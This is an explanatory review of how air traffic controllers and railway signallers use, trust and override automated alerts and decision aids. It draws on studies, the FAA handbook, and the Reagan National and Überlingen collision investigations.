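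Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that 62% of alerts in en route airspace and 44% around airports are a nuisance, while the NTSB puts the figure at 81 to 87%. The lower figures probably leave out alerts that came after the controller had already acted. If 44% of alerts around airports get no response, and controllers had already acted in 67% of the rest, then about 81% gave them nothing to do. The same calculation for en route alerts gives about 87%.

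### Do controllers ignore true alerts?

Many false alerts may lead people to respond late to a true one, or not at all, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in recorded radar tracks of real traffic around 495 alerts at five American en route facilities. They used the tracks to judge whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

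About 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% at one facility to 58% at another. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to do nothing, which is evidence against the idea that false alerts breed neglect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, the conference version of the study, reports that losses of separation were no more common at those facilities either. In that version, 47% of 497 alerts were false.

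The researchers also found that controllers often acted before the alert. This is reassuring about safety, but it makes the study a weaker test of whether controllers trust alerts. A controller who has already turned an aircraft is not responding to the alert, and radar tracks cannot show what the controller thought of it. Five facilities is also a small sample for finding a trend, and even at the best of them, more than a quarter of alerts were false. If controllers at all five had become equally sceptical, comparing the facilities would not reveal it.

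The result is evidence against the view that a false-alert rate near one half makes controllers ignore true alerts, but it may not hold at much higher rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 alerts from a control system for upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, so controllers there had very little reason to expect that the next alert would be real.

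### False alarms and misses do different harm

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, argued that false alarms and misses affect different behaviour. False alarms reduce compliance, so people act more slowly when an alert sounds, while misses reduce reliance, so people stop assuming that silence means safety and go back to checking for themselves.

False alarms and missed conflicts therefore cause different problems. A controller who gets many false alarms may respond too late to a real conflict. If the system often misses conflicts, the controller may catch them by watching the radar more closely, but will have less time for radio calls and planning. An overall reliability figure doesn't show which problem to expect, because two systems can both be right 90% of the time when one's errors are mostly false alarms and the other's are mostly missed conflicts.

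Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested part of the idea on student pilots. The students did a tracking task that stood in for flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. When the display gave more false alerts, they complied less often, as Meyer's argument predicts, and did better at the tracking task, presumably because they interrupted it less. It can thus be sensible to ignore some alerts to protect other work, provided that those alerts are false.

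In practice the division is probably less clear. Someone who has heard false alarms all morning may conclude that the system works badly in general, and also stop trusting it when it gives no alarm.

### Is 70% the minimum?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed experiments on diagnostic aids, which judge whether something is wrong, and estimated in 2007 that an aid less than about 70% reliable can be worse than none. People could ignore a bad aid and do as well as before, so if they do worse, they must have followed some of its mistakes or given it time and attention that they needed for the task.

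The number is useful as a warning but too simple as a rule, because whether an aid helps depends on how well people do without it. Someone who does little better than guessing could gain from an aid that is right 65% of the time, whereas a controller who almost never misses a conflict would probably gain nothing from it.

An alert's measured accuracy also depends on what one counts. In the invented example earlier, the alert was right in 99% of encounters, but only 9% of its alerts were real. It would pass a 70% test on the first measure and fall far short on the second. The FAA had this problem when it sought a standard for its conflict probe, a tool that predicts conflicts further ahead than the alert does. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, reported that the probe's accuracy could look very high or very low depending on the method of analysis. The en route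 alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied were true only 55% of the time, but there was no sign that they left controllers worse off.

### When a good aid fails once

A very reliable aid creates a different problem, because controllers may get out of the habit of checking for conflicts themselves. A controller who assumes that no alert means no conflict is almost always right, and checking everything by hand would take effort needed for other aircraft. The assumption does harm only when the aid misses a conflict.

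Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested an aid that pointed out conflicts to experienced controllers in simulations of a future system in which pilots choose more of their own routes. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. When it was imperfect, controllers using it were less likely to detect a particular conflict than controllers without an aid.

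Ericka Rovira and Raja Parasuraman (2010) compared the effects of missed conflicts and false alarms in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management*. Twelve fully qualified controllers each worked four half-hour scenarios. With a reliable aid, they found conflicts faster and more accurately than by hand. With a highly reliable but imperfect aid, detection fell to 25% when the aid's errors were missed conflicts and to 50% when they were false alarms.

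Those figures are alarming, but they rest on few events. Because the failures had to be rare, each of the 12 controllers met very few. The controllers were also working in an imagined future system where they were not responsible for some of the aircraft. They had no colleague beside them and had not had years to learn the aid's weaknesses. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the percentages should not be applied to a real control room.

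Where controllers look may explain part of it. In *Decision support automation research in the en route air traffic control environment*, 16 controllers worked simulated traffic with paper strips, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or with a conflict probe that also let them try out route changes. With more automation, the controllers who handled flight data looked less at the radar and more at the tool. The controllers were also less aware of the traffic situation and had a higher workload. Yet where the expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better with more automation. An aid can therefore improve ordinary work while leading controllers to look less at the display they would need if it failed.

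### The FAA's experiment with an imperfect tool

Conflict alerts and probes only identify problems, but traffic flow managers also use tools that suggest solutions. In *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017) tested how the quality of such suggestions affects the people who use them. Their 16 volunteers worked at an FAA research centre but had no experience of managing traffic flow.

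In each of ten scenarios, a participant had four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm. Every flight had six open routes, and each route had a score based on weather, congestion and delay. Participants could look up the details of a route, but each look took three seconds. Meanwhile, they had to report crowded airspace and answer messages, with ten of each in the busy scenarios and four of each in the others.

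In eight scenarios, the tool recommended either one route or three. When it was good and recommended only one, it picked the best route for four of the five flights and the second-best for the other, a reliability of 80%. When it was poor, it picked only the second- or third-best route. Its reliability by that measure was 0%, although the second-best of six routes still has some use.

Participants scored higher with the good tool. The poor tool did the most harm when they were busy, because they had little time to look for a better route. But the effects were modest. Average scores in the main comparisons all lay between 4,060 and 4,260 out of 5,000, so neither workload nor reliability changed the score by as much as 5%. The experiment measured route quality rather than whether people noticed failures, so it gives no detection rate to compare with Rovira and Parasuraman's.

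Half of the participants had learned beforehand when to trust the tool. It used one of two algorithms, one that worked well for eastbound flights and one for westbound, and the screen showed which was in use. This knowledge made no difference in quiet scenarios, but in busy ones the trained group did better, probably because they knew when they could save time by taking the suggestion. Each group had only eight people, but the result fits the earlier argument that people gain from a tool by knowing which cases it gets wrong.

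Participants also rated how much they had relied on the tool, from 1 to 10. The average was 6.5 when the tool was good and 4.1 when it was poor, so they had noticed the difference. Woroch and colleagues say that people relied on it more when busy, but the averages they report are 5.14 for quiet scenarios and 5.16 for busy ones. Either one number is a misprint or the difference is too small to matter.

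### What the FAA's handbook recommends

Two of the researchers, Zingale and Woroch, then wrote a guide for designers, the *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (2019). It draws on published research, the experiment with novices, and interviews with six people who had attended workshops on the FAA's tools. Its main advice is to tell users how reliable a tool is and under which conditions it works better or worse, to make any failure obvious on the screen, and to have users practise working without the tool.

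This is mostly sound, and the training result supports the part about conditions. Some of the more specific rules have weaker support.

The handbook says that a tool should give a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable, and it cites two findings. The first, as the handbook describes it, is that alerts are useful at 70 to 75% accuracy, especially when people are busy. The second comes from an experiment on resolution advice by Trapsilawati and colleagues (2015), in which people did better with the less reliable version than with no advice, but that version still solved 80% of conflicts without creating new ones. Neither result shows that a recommendation right 70% of the time is good enough. In their earlier report, Woroch and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how reliable such a tool needs to be.

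According to the handbook, designers should also offer one recommendation when reliability is high and several when it is low. The experiment supports only the first part of this advice. With the good tool, participants did better with one recommendation than with three. The handbook reports that three worked better with the poor tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The advice to show people an aid's reliability also has a complication. In an experiment by Douglas Wiegmann, an aid was right in 80% of trials. Some participants accepted nearly everything it suggested, while others accepted about 82%, apparently trying to match its success rate. Matching works badly unless people can tell which suggestions are wrong. Someone who accepts a random 80% of yes-or-no answers from an aid that is right 80% of the time will be right in only 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2),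 while someone who accepts them all will be right in 80%.

The 2017 report cites this experiment as a reason not to give users a percentage, and says people matched the aid's "purported reliability". The handbook describes the same participants as unaware of how reliable the aid was, and cites the experiment as a reason to tell users. The FAA's own experiment offers a safer lesson, which is that people can act on being told a tool is weak on westbound flights, but not on a bare figure of 80%.

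Zingale and Woroch acknowledge that research on these tools in air traffic control is limited, and they offer their guidelines as the best available at the time. Designers should therefore treat the 70% figure as provisional.

### The collision near Reagan National

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. A conflict alert had sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. The NTSB does not say that the accident happened because the controller had heard too many false alerts.

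One controller was handling both the helicopters and the aircraft using the runways, jobs that the tower could have split between two people. In the 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, five of them helicopters. About two minutes before the collision, he had pointed out the jet to the helicopter crew. Their instructor pilot said they could see it and asked for visual separation, an arrangement in which pilots take responsibility for keeping clear of an aircraft they have in sight. The controller agreed. It was dark, and the jet was then 6.5 miles away, one of five airliners approaching from the south.

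| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 seconds | The conflict alert begins. The controller is finishing an exchange with another helicopter. |
| 20 seconds | He asks the Army crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 17 seconds | He tells them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots presses a transmit switch at that moment, which blocks most of the instruction. |
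| 15 seconds | The instructor pilot says they have an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation again. The controller approves. |
| 7 seconds | The alert stops. |
| 5 seconds | Another airliner calls the tower, and the controller turns to it. |
| 0 seconds | The alert starts again as the aircraft collide. |

The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart on converging courses when the alert began, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026), a presentation to the board by the investigator who led its air traffic control group. The controller saw the same flashing letters and heard the same tone that any other conflict, even a harmless one, would have produced. The alert did not propose a way to resolve the conflict.

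The controller spoke to the right helicopter about the right jet six seconds after the automated warning began, so he did not ignore it. But the NTSB criticised what he said. FAA rules called for a safety alert, an urgent radio message that gives the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an instruction such as an immediate turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that if he had sent one to either crew, they could have acted at once to avoid the collision. It suggested that he did not because he was busy and short of time, and asking a question and saying "pass behind" took less thought than composing a safety alert.

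The board did not list the alert itself among the causes and contributing factors. It mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and failing to act on warnings about it, and the air traffic system for depending too much on visual separation. It also cited the tower team's workload, the lack of safety alerts to the crews, and failures by the helicopter crew and the Army. The jet's TCAS gave its pilots a traffic warning but no command to climb or descend, because it does not issue such commands at low altitude.

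#### What the board said about the alerts

Controllers at the tower told investigators that conflict alerts were common there, and that they often came when aircraft were already moving apart or after the controller had dealt with the problem. In the half hour before the collision, the alert tone was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. Some of these transmissions came during the same alert, and the radar replay showed five alerts in the final 18 minutes.

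Visual separation may be one reason there are so many alerts. The FAA sets no minimum distance for it, so a helicopter can pass close to an airliner with the controller's approval and still set off the alert.

The NTSB warned that frequent nuisance alerts "may desensitize controllers and lead to poor responses to critical alerts". Wilson (2026), who led the investigation's human performance work, called this "a concern" in her presentation to the board. Both were describing a risk, and the board did not find that this controller had become desensitised. His quick call to the helicopter is some evidence that he had not.

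The tower's supervisor is a more plausible candidate, since he was supposed to watch for conflicts and could not remember the alert. But the board blamed complacency and reduced alertness after more than two hours in that position without a break. He also remembered the traumatic night poorly, so his failure to recall the alert doesn't prove he missed it when it sounded.

The board recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect how severe a conflict is and train controllers to use the new version. It expected this to reduce mental effort and probably speed up responses to the most critical alerts. Speed was a small part of the problem in this accident, since an instant response would have gained six seconds. A clear sign of danger might also have led the controller to order a turn instead of asking a question, but that is a guess, and the board did not claim that a better alert would have prevented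 the collision.

An FAA manager told the board that software could already give different colours or sounds depending on which of the three algorithms had triggered an alert. This would differ somewhat from showing severity, since a fast-closing conflict on a straight path can be more dangerous than two aircraft that are close but moving apart. Some evidence supports showing fewer kinds of alert. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) tested conflict probe alerts with eight controllers and concluded that showing only the red ones would probably help, while adding yellow ones might overload people. Software that grades alerts will also sometimes wrongly grade a real conflict as less critical. Controllers who had learned to leave milder alerts for later might then respond more slowly than they do now.

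## How do railway signallers decide when to override automation?

On many British railway lines, automatic route setting (ARS) moves the points and clears the signals for each train according to the timetable. Signalling centres have used it since the late 1980s. When late running brings two trains into conflict, ARS also selects which goes first. Its choice takes effect unless the signaller intervenes, whereas advisory tools such as conflict alerts and resolution advice have no effect unless a controller acts on them. Signallers routinely overrule ARS.

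### Stopping an action or judging a proposal

Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, explains why ARS is hard to overrule. ARS repeats its calculations every 10 seconds and does not show in advance which train it will favour. A signaller can type in a query about a particular train, but the answer may have changed by the time the software sets the route. Signallers also avoid turning a signal back to red in front of an approaching train unless they have to. It is therefore best for them to intervene before ARS sets the route.

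One signaller complained that automatic route setting (ARS) gave trains more priority the later they ran, so a late, heavy freight train could cross in front of several expresses and make them all brake. To prevent this, a signaller has to spot the freight train early, guess that ARS will give it priority, and block its route.

Some tools only propose a new train order and leave the decision to the user. Charles (2014), in *Using Cognitive Artefacts to Aid Decision-Making in Railway Signalling Operations*, studied one called Train Graph, which Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's tracks and signals, began to introduce in 2010. The first version plotted each train's position against time and marked where late trains would get in each other's way. A later version also listed possible solutions and the predicted delay for each. The user has to judge whether any of them is better than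 their own plan.

A mistake by ARS should not cause a collision, because its routes still have to pass through the interlocking. Signallers told Balfe that they trusted the interlocking completely, even if they had doubts about ARS. The usual result of a bad ARS decision is delay, so a signaller can let it run in places where it normally does well.

### Three levels of automation on a simulator

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested how much ARS helps. Six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there, worked the same half hour of timetable three times on a training simulator. In one run they set every route by hand. In another they could use auto-routes, which send every train along a fixed path until the signaller cancels it. In the third they had ARS. The order of the runs varied. After 15 minutes of normal running, a researcher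 announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signallers had to send trains around it.

The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored each run against the timetable. The counts in the last two rows of the table come from Balfe's thesis, which covers the same experiment. A reminder is a marker on the screen that blocks a route.

| Average | By hand | Auto-routes | ARS |
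|---|---|---|---|
| Workload in normal running | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the platform closed | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Performance score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Routes set by the signaller per run | 254 | 81 | 31 |
| Reminders placed per run | 4 | 6 | 27 |

Signallers performed significantly better with either kind of automation than by hand. The three-point gap between ARS and auto-routes was not significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Auto-routes, the simpler system, therefore provided much of the benefit without making any decisions about train order. Scores varied least with ARS, so its main advantage may be consistency.

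The simulator gave only one score per run, so the scores cannot show how well ARS performed after the platform closed. The low scores under manual control may also reflect the time it takes to set 254 routes by hand more than poor decisions.

ARS reduced workload by 2.6 points in normal running but only 1.8 points after the closure. Researchers call automation "clumsy" if it helps when people have little to do but burdens them when they are busy. Balfe's thesis concluded that the label did not fit, because workload was still lowest with ARS. The later article suggested that it might fit, because workload rose steeply after the closure. ARS helped less after the closure, but in this experiment it was never worse than having no automation.

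This was a mild test. Fifteen minutes is too short for delays to spread far, and the researchers chose a platform closure because it needed few phone calls and little use of the rule book, whereas real disruption often involves plenty of both.

#### Where the signallers looked

With automatic route setting (ARS), signallers sat back and watched the screens for an average of six minutes in every 15, compared with about 20 seconds when they set routes by hand. Some sat back far more than others. When the platform closed, those using ARS sat up and became more involved.

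Balfe also tracked the signallers' eye movements, but poor lighting and calibration problems left usable data from only 11 of the 18 runs. The recordings showed which broad area of the track diagram a signaller was looking at, but not which train or signal.

Signallers spent about two-thirds of the time on the first of two overview screens. The area they watched most was Bow, the part of that screen where trains from London entered during the simulated evening peak. They looked at Bow 37% of the time with ARS, 36% with auto-routes and 30% when working by hand. The share also rose from 32% before the platform closed to 37% afterwards.

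It makes sense that signallers with fewer routes to set would watch the area where they would next have to make a decision. In interviews, signallers told Balfe that they watched the approach to a junction more than the junction itself. But the differences were significant in only one of the eight areas, Bow, and with so few usable runs, they could be due to chance.

### Trust in the real system

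Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, compared signallers who all used the same system to control real trains. A researcher sat with 21 of them at four signalling centres, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes during the evening peak, and noted every five seconds what they were doing.

On average, signallers spent 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening (ranging from 1% to 19%) and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. They spent the rest on planning, communication and, at one centre, level crossings. One signaller chose to work without Automatic Route Setting (ARS). No signaller left the workstation for three minutes or more.

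Each signaller then rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. The researchers ranked signallers against others observed at the same workstation, because some workstations are busier. After leaving out repeat visits and two sessions with significant disruption, they compared the eight who intervened least with the five who intervened most.

The eight signallers who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and reliable, thought it gave clearer information about what it was going to do, had more faith that it would cope with unexpected situations, and trusted it more overall. Answers differed significantly on 7 of the 19 statements, when chance alone would produce about one such difference. They did not differ significantly on the statements about competence, meaning how well ARS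 does its job.

Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more in real control rooms than competence, which laboratory studies have usually found to be most important. A simpler explanation for the competence result is that the signallers held nearly the same opinions. They all agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Shared opinions cannot explain why some signallers intervene more than others, though they could still explain why all of them step in when things go wrong.

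The signallers also rated their own understanding of ARS, and nobody tested it. Those who let ARS run may have felt they understood it because they were comfortable with it, or may have learned more by watching it work. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so a signaller's group may partly depend on the day they were observed.

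The researchers describe interventions as disuse of the automation, which is too harsh. The study did not measure whether interventions caused or prevented delay, so a signaller who intervened often may have been the best in the group.

Still, it makes sense that understanding ARS would reduce interventions. Signallers who can predict what it will do can concentrate on the few trains it is likely to mishandle, instead of guarding against many mistakes it would never make.

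One of Balfe's interviews supports this. At one centre, ARS followed the timetable and did not decide between conflicting trains, because there had been no money to program it for the junctions. The signaller there said he could predict it and called it "excellent". He was the only one of the ten interviewees who praised ARS without reservation, although his version could do less than the others.

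### How signallers worked around ARS

Most of the other signallers found ARS hard to predict. Balfe interviewed eight working signallers and two former ones, and studied videos from 1999 in which another eight talked about their work. One of the former signallers estimated that ARS did what it should 85 to 95% of the time, but it was difficult to know when it would not.

Part of the trouble was how Automatic Route Setting (ARS) resolved conflicts. Programmers had given each junction its own weightings, which signallers could not see and which were expensive to change. Signallers had no standard training in ARS, and those new to a workstation learned it with ARS switched off. One signaller said the system still surprised him after 17 years of using it.

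Other failures came from missing information. If planners left a single code out of a train's timetable entry, ARS ignored the train. If they did not enter engineering work, ARS could try to send trains through the closed section. It could also give priority to a train that had broken down and hold others behind it without alerting anyone.

ARS's priorities could also be out of date. After programmers had set it up, the railway introduced a target that penalised trains for arriving five or more minutes late. ARS tended to favour the more delayed train, but a signaller might now favour a train running four minutes late over one already twelve minutes late, since only the first could still avoid the penalty.

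Signallers could switch Automatic Route Setting (ARS) off for part of their area, take a single train out of its control, or set a route themselves before ARS did. Many preferred to use reminders. These began as physical caps that signallers put over a lever to stop themselves sending a train towards a hazard, such as people working on the track. The electronic version also blocks ARS, so signallers used it to hold one train back until another had passed.

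Signallers had to protect the closed platform in all three simulator runs, but they placed 27 reminders with automatic route setting (ARS) and no more than 6 without it, so most of the 27 were probably there to control the software. Signallers rarely switched ARS off for part of the area.

This workaround is clever but could be dangerous, because someone who removes reminders all day to let trains through may eventually remove one that is protecting a track worker. Only one of the working signallers Balfe interviewed was worried about this, though both former signallers said reminders were not meant for controlling ARS. Balfe suggests giving signallers a separate tool for that purpose, with a different name and appearance.

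Some signallers also had a reason to leave ARS alone even when they could see a mistake coming, because the railway records who caused each delay. One said that if he stopped a "stupid move", the delay would be attributed to him, but if he let it happen, ARS would be blamed. Most of the others felt responsible for the trains whatever ARS did. Still, a signaller may rarely intervene because he wants to avoid blame, not because he trusts ARS.

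### Why people used some aids and not others

ARS came with two aids meant to save signallers work. Special timing patterns are ready-made routes for single trains that ARS cannot find in the timetable. The signaller types in the train's number and the name of the pattern, and ARS sets the route. Signallers used them often, especially for freight. Contingency plans were supposed to do the same for every train affected by a blocked line, but Balfe found no signaller who had ever used one. The plans were too rigid to fit real incidents, and signallers had no time during an incident to look them up in a manual.

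To study the Train Graph tool, Charles interviewed 20 people at 11 sites and collected 138 questionnaires, mainly from shift managers in signal boxes and from controllers who oversee longer stretches of line. People's existing knowledge and experience affected whether they thought the tool was relevant to their job, and their trust in its information affected whether they found it useful and easy to use.

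Judging by Charles's figures, usefulness counted for more than trust. Among the 48 people who already had Train Graph, the intention to keep using it correlated most strongly with the belief that it improved their job performance, at 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.66 for finding it easy to use and 0.57 for trusting its information. People who like a tool tend to rate everything about it highly, which probably raised all three figures. A trusted tool may still go unused if it does not help with the job, and shift managers found Train Graph more useful than route control managers did.

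The 90 new users were significantly more positive than the existing users on 14 of 20 statements, but this is poor evidence that enthusiasm for the tool fades with use. The new users had just finished their training and gave their answers to the trainers, while only about a quarter of the existing users replied to an online survey.

#### When the software checks the person's plan

Charles also tested a tool that let the user propose a solution and then checked it. Signallers had devised a paper chart, called the Docker, to track which trains were at which platforms. Charles compared this kind of chart with a printed list and an electronic version of the chart. About 60 people with no signalling experience, divided among the three formats, solved ten problems involving late trains or closed platforms. Those with the electronic chart dragged trains to other platforms, and colours showed whether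 each move would work.

The electronic chart was the quickest in seven of the ten problems. It generally led to the least delay, and nobody who used it chose a forbidden move. Users also found that it took less effort than the list.

The electronic chart did not always lead to the neatest solution. In one problem, a platform closed and two trains had to move. With the paper chart, everyone who avoided delay moved the train with the longer stop first, because it was harder to place. With the electronic chart, only half of those who avoided delay did this. Others dragged the first train until it turned green and then had fewer places for the second, so the trains ended up further from their original platforms.

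The colours showed whether a move was possible but not whether it was good, and people often stopped looking once they found a green move. Many of Morar's students had likewise stopped checking once a suggested ramp rate fitted the graph. Experienced signallers might look further ahead, but Charles left them out of this experiment to separate the effect of the display from that of experience.

### Newer AI tools

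Few studies of newer AI tools cover railways. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) found 81 studies across all industries. They looked closely at 25 published since 2015 that dealt with trust, explanations or situational awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next). Only two of the 25 were about railways.

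Twelve of the 25 studies dealt with trust, but Mancuso and colleagues say that researchers seldom measured it rigorously. They typically asked people how much they trusted the system's suggestions. Only 11 of the studies involved users in assessing the tool. The ARS study had only 21 signallers, but it compared what they said about trust with what they did at work.

The review probably underestimates the amount of railway research. Its search used terms such as "control room", "decision support system" and "artificial intelligence", and could have missed papers that use words like "signaller" or "dispatcher". Older automation such as ARS would also not count as AI in many searches. Even so, two studies are very little evidence on which to base the design of a new tool.

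AI that only proposed a train order could avoid the worst problem with ARS, because signallers would see the plan before it took effect instead of having to guess it. They would still need time to judge it. If the plan arrived 20 seconds before a train reached the junction, they could do little except accept it or use their own.

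## Who answers for the decision to follow or refuse the advice?

One signaller Balfe interviewed had a reason to let automatic route setting make mistakes, because the railway would attribute the delay to him if he stepped in. In air traffic control, rulebooks specify who must act on which warning, and courts have had to decide who was at fault when people were still killed or injured. When officials stress that people make the decisions with SMART, they are also saying who will answer for those decisions.

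### What the rulebooks require

American controllers work under an FAA order, *Air Traffic Control* (2025), whose second chapter, *General Control*, sets out their basic duties. Their first priority is to separate aircraft and issue safety alerts, the urgent warnings that the crews near Reagan National never received. Controllers may not assume that a colleague responsible for the aircraft has already seen the danger.

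The duty to warn pilots begins when the controller becomes aware of the danger, which may be before or after a conflict alert sounds. A controller who looks at an alert and judges it false does not have to warn the pilots. But the alert makes it harder for the controller to claim afterwards that they could not have known about the danger.

Procedures set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards for aviation, require a controller who receives the alert to assess the situation without delay and, if necessary, act to keep the aircraft properly separated. Under both sets of rules, controllers are responsible for how they judge an alert but do not have to accept it as correct.

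Pilots have much less freedom with TCAS. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of the Überlingen collision, explains that TCAS signals nearby aircraft, uses their replies to work out their distance and height, and calculates the time until they are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew of traffic when that time falls below 48 seconds, and at 35 seconds it commands a climb or a descent. If both aircraft have the equipment, their units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without asking the controller first. An FAA circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility" for what follows.

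Once a pilot reports following a TCAS command, the FAA forbids the controller to give an instruction that contradicts it. ICAO goes further and tells the controller not to try to change the aircraft's path at all until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. Under the FAA's order, the controller stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others when its manoeuvre begins, and becomes responsible again when, for example, it is back at its assigned height. In the meantime, the controller must keep warning pilots about traffic and high ground, and may not assume that the other aircraft is also following TCAS.

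Under these rules, responsibility shifts when the manoeuvre begins, but the controller doesn't learn of the manoeuvre until several seconds later, when the pilot has time to report it. Until then, a controller acting in good faith may instruct the pilot to fly the opposite way.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a DHL cargo Boeing 757 near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 69 of them on the Tupolev. Most of the Tupolev's passengers were schoolchildren going on holiday.

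Germany had delegated this airspace to the Swiss control centre in Zurich. Two controllers had come on duty that evening, but one had gone to rest, as managers had allowed for years when traffic was light. The other was covering two radar positions and a supervisor's duties, according to Johnson (2004). Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* examined the German investigation for EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic control.

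Technicians were working on the main computer system that night. The visual conflict alert was off, and paper strips had replaced some functions of the flight-plan software. The main telephone line was also down, and someone had programmed the backup wrongly. Then a delayed Airbus unexpectedly approached nearby Friedrichshafen airport. The controller had to handle it on a different radio frequency and a second screen ten feet from the first.

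About nine minutes before the collision, the controller let the DHL aircraft climb to 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was approaching at the same height, but Johnson notes that the paper strips did not show a conflict.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 48 seconds | A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, has a conflict alert on his own screen and begins calling Zurich. He tries three times but cannot get through. |
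| 43 seconds | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 seconds | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the DHL aircraft to descend. The DHL crew obeys. On the Tupolev, a co-pilot points out that TCAS says "climb", and the commander replies, "He is guiding us down." |
| 32 seconds | The audible part of Zurich's conflict alert sounds. |
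| 29 seconds | The controller repeats his order to descend, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it. |
| 19 seconds | He tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is ahead to their right. It is on their left. |
| 13 seconds | The DHL crew reports a TCAS descent. The controller is busy with the Airbus. |
| 8 seconds | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 5 seconds | The co-pilot says again that TCAS says "climb". |
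| 0 seconds | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller's order came too late to preserve the required separation, but it might still have prevented the collision. If the DHL crew had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have crossed about 1,100 feet below them. If the Tupolev crew had followed TCAS and climbed, the aircraft would have moved apart vertically. They collided because the Tupolev crew obeyed the controller while the DHL crew obeyed TCAS.

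There is good reason to treat TCAS differently from other advice. A controller who rejects resolution advice usually instructs both aircraft, and so can make sure that the alternative works. But a pilot who rejects a TCAS command is relying on a private judgement while the other crew flies a manoeuvre that depends on the first pilot following the command. Even a pilot whose judgement was usually better than the machine's would do harm by using it then.

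The Tupolev crew's documents did not make clear whether to obey air traffic control or the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) when the two conflicted. Their flight manual described obeying air traffic control as the most important way to avoid a collision and called TCAS an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but elsewhere instructed pilots to follow it even against a controller's instruction. The DHL crew's manual clearly instructed them to follow a TCAS command at once. Investigators concluded that both crews had acted as their airlines had trained them to.

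The controller could not see the TCAS commands on his screen. He could have learned of them only from the DHL crew's report, which came 13 seconds before the collision. The rule against contradicting TCAS would not have prevented either of his orders to descend, because he gave both before that report. The investigators recommended sending TCAS commands to controllers' displays automatically.

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew kept descending against the TCAS command. It also found underlying causes in contradictory international rules and a management that tolerated having only one controller on duty at night.

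Johnson thought the BFU had said too little about preparation for the maintenance. It had recommended better planning of such work and a backup telephone system, but had not listed the lack of either among the causes. He found that the Swiss organisations had good written safety procedures but lacked the people and experience to carry them out, and that they had missed the chance to learn from two earlier incidents with similarities to the accident.

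### The warning from Japan, and the change of rule

On 31 January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in much the same way. A conflict alert at the Tokyo control centre correctly identified a climbing Boeing 747 and a DC-10 in level flight. A trainee controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, but confused the flight numbers and told the 747 instead. His supervisor tried to intervene but addressed an instruction to a flight number that belonged to neither aircraft.

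TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, as the controller had told him to, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were descending. The crews could see each other, and the 747 dived beneath the DC-10 at the last moment. Seven passengers and two cabin attendants on the 747 were seriously injured.

Investigators in both countries made recommendations to ICAO. In October 2002 the BFU asked it to give TCAS priority over controllers' instructions, and ICAO did so in November 2003. Under its procedures, pilots must now follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the command.

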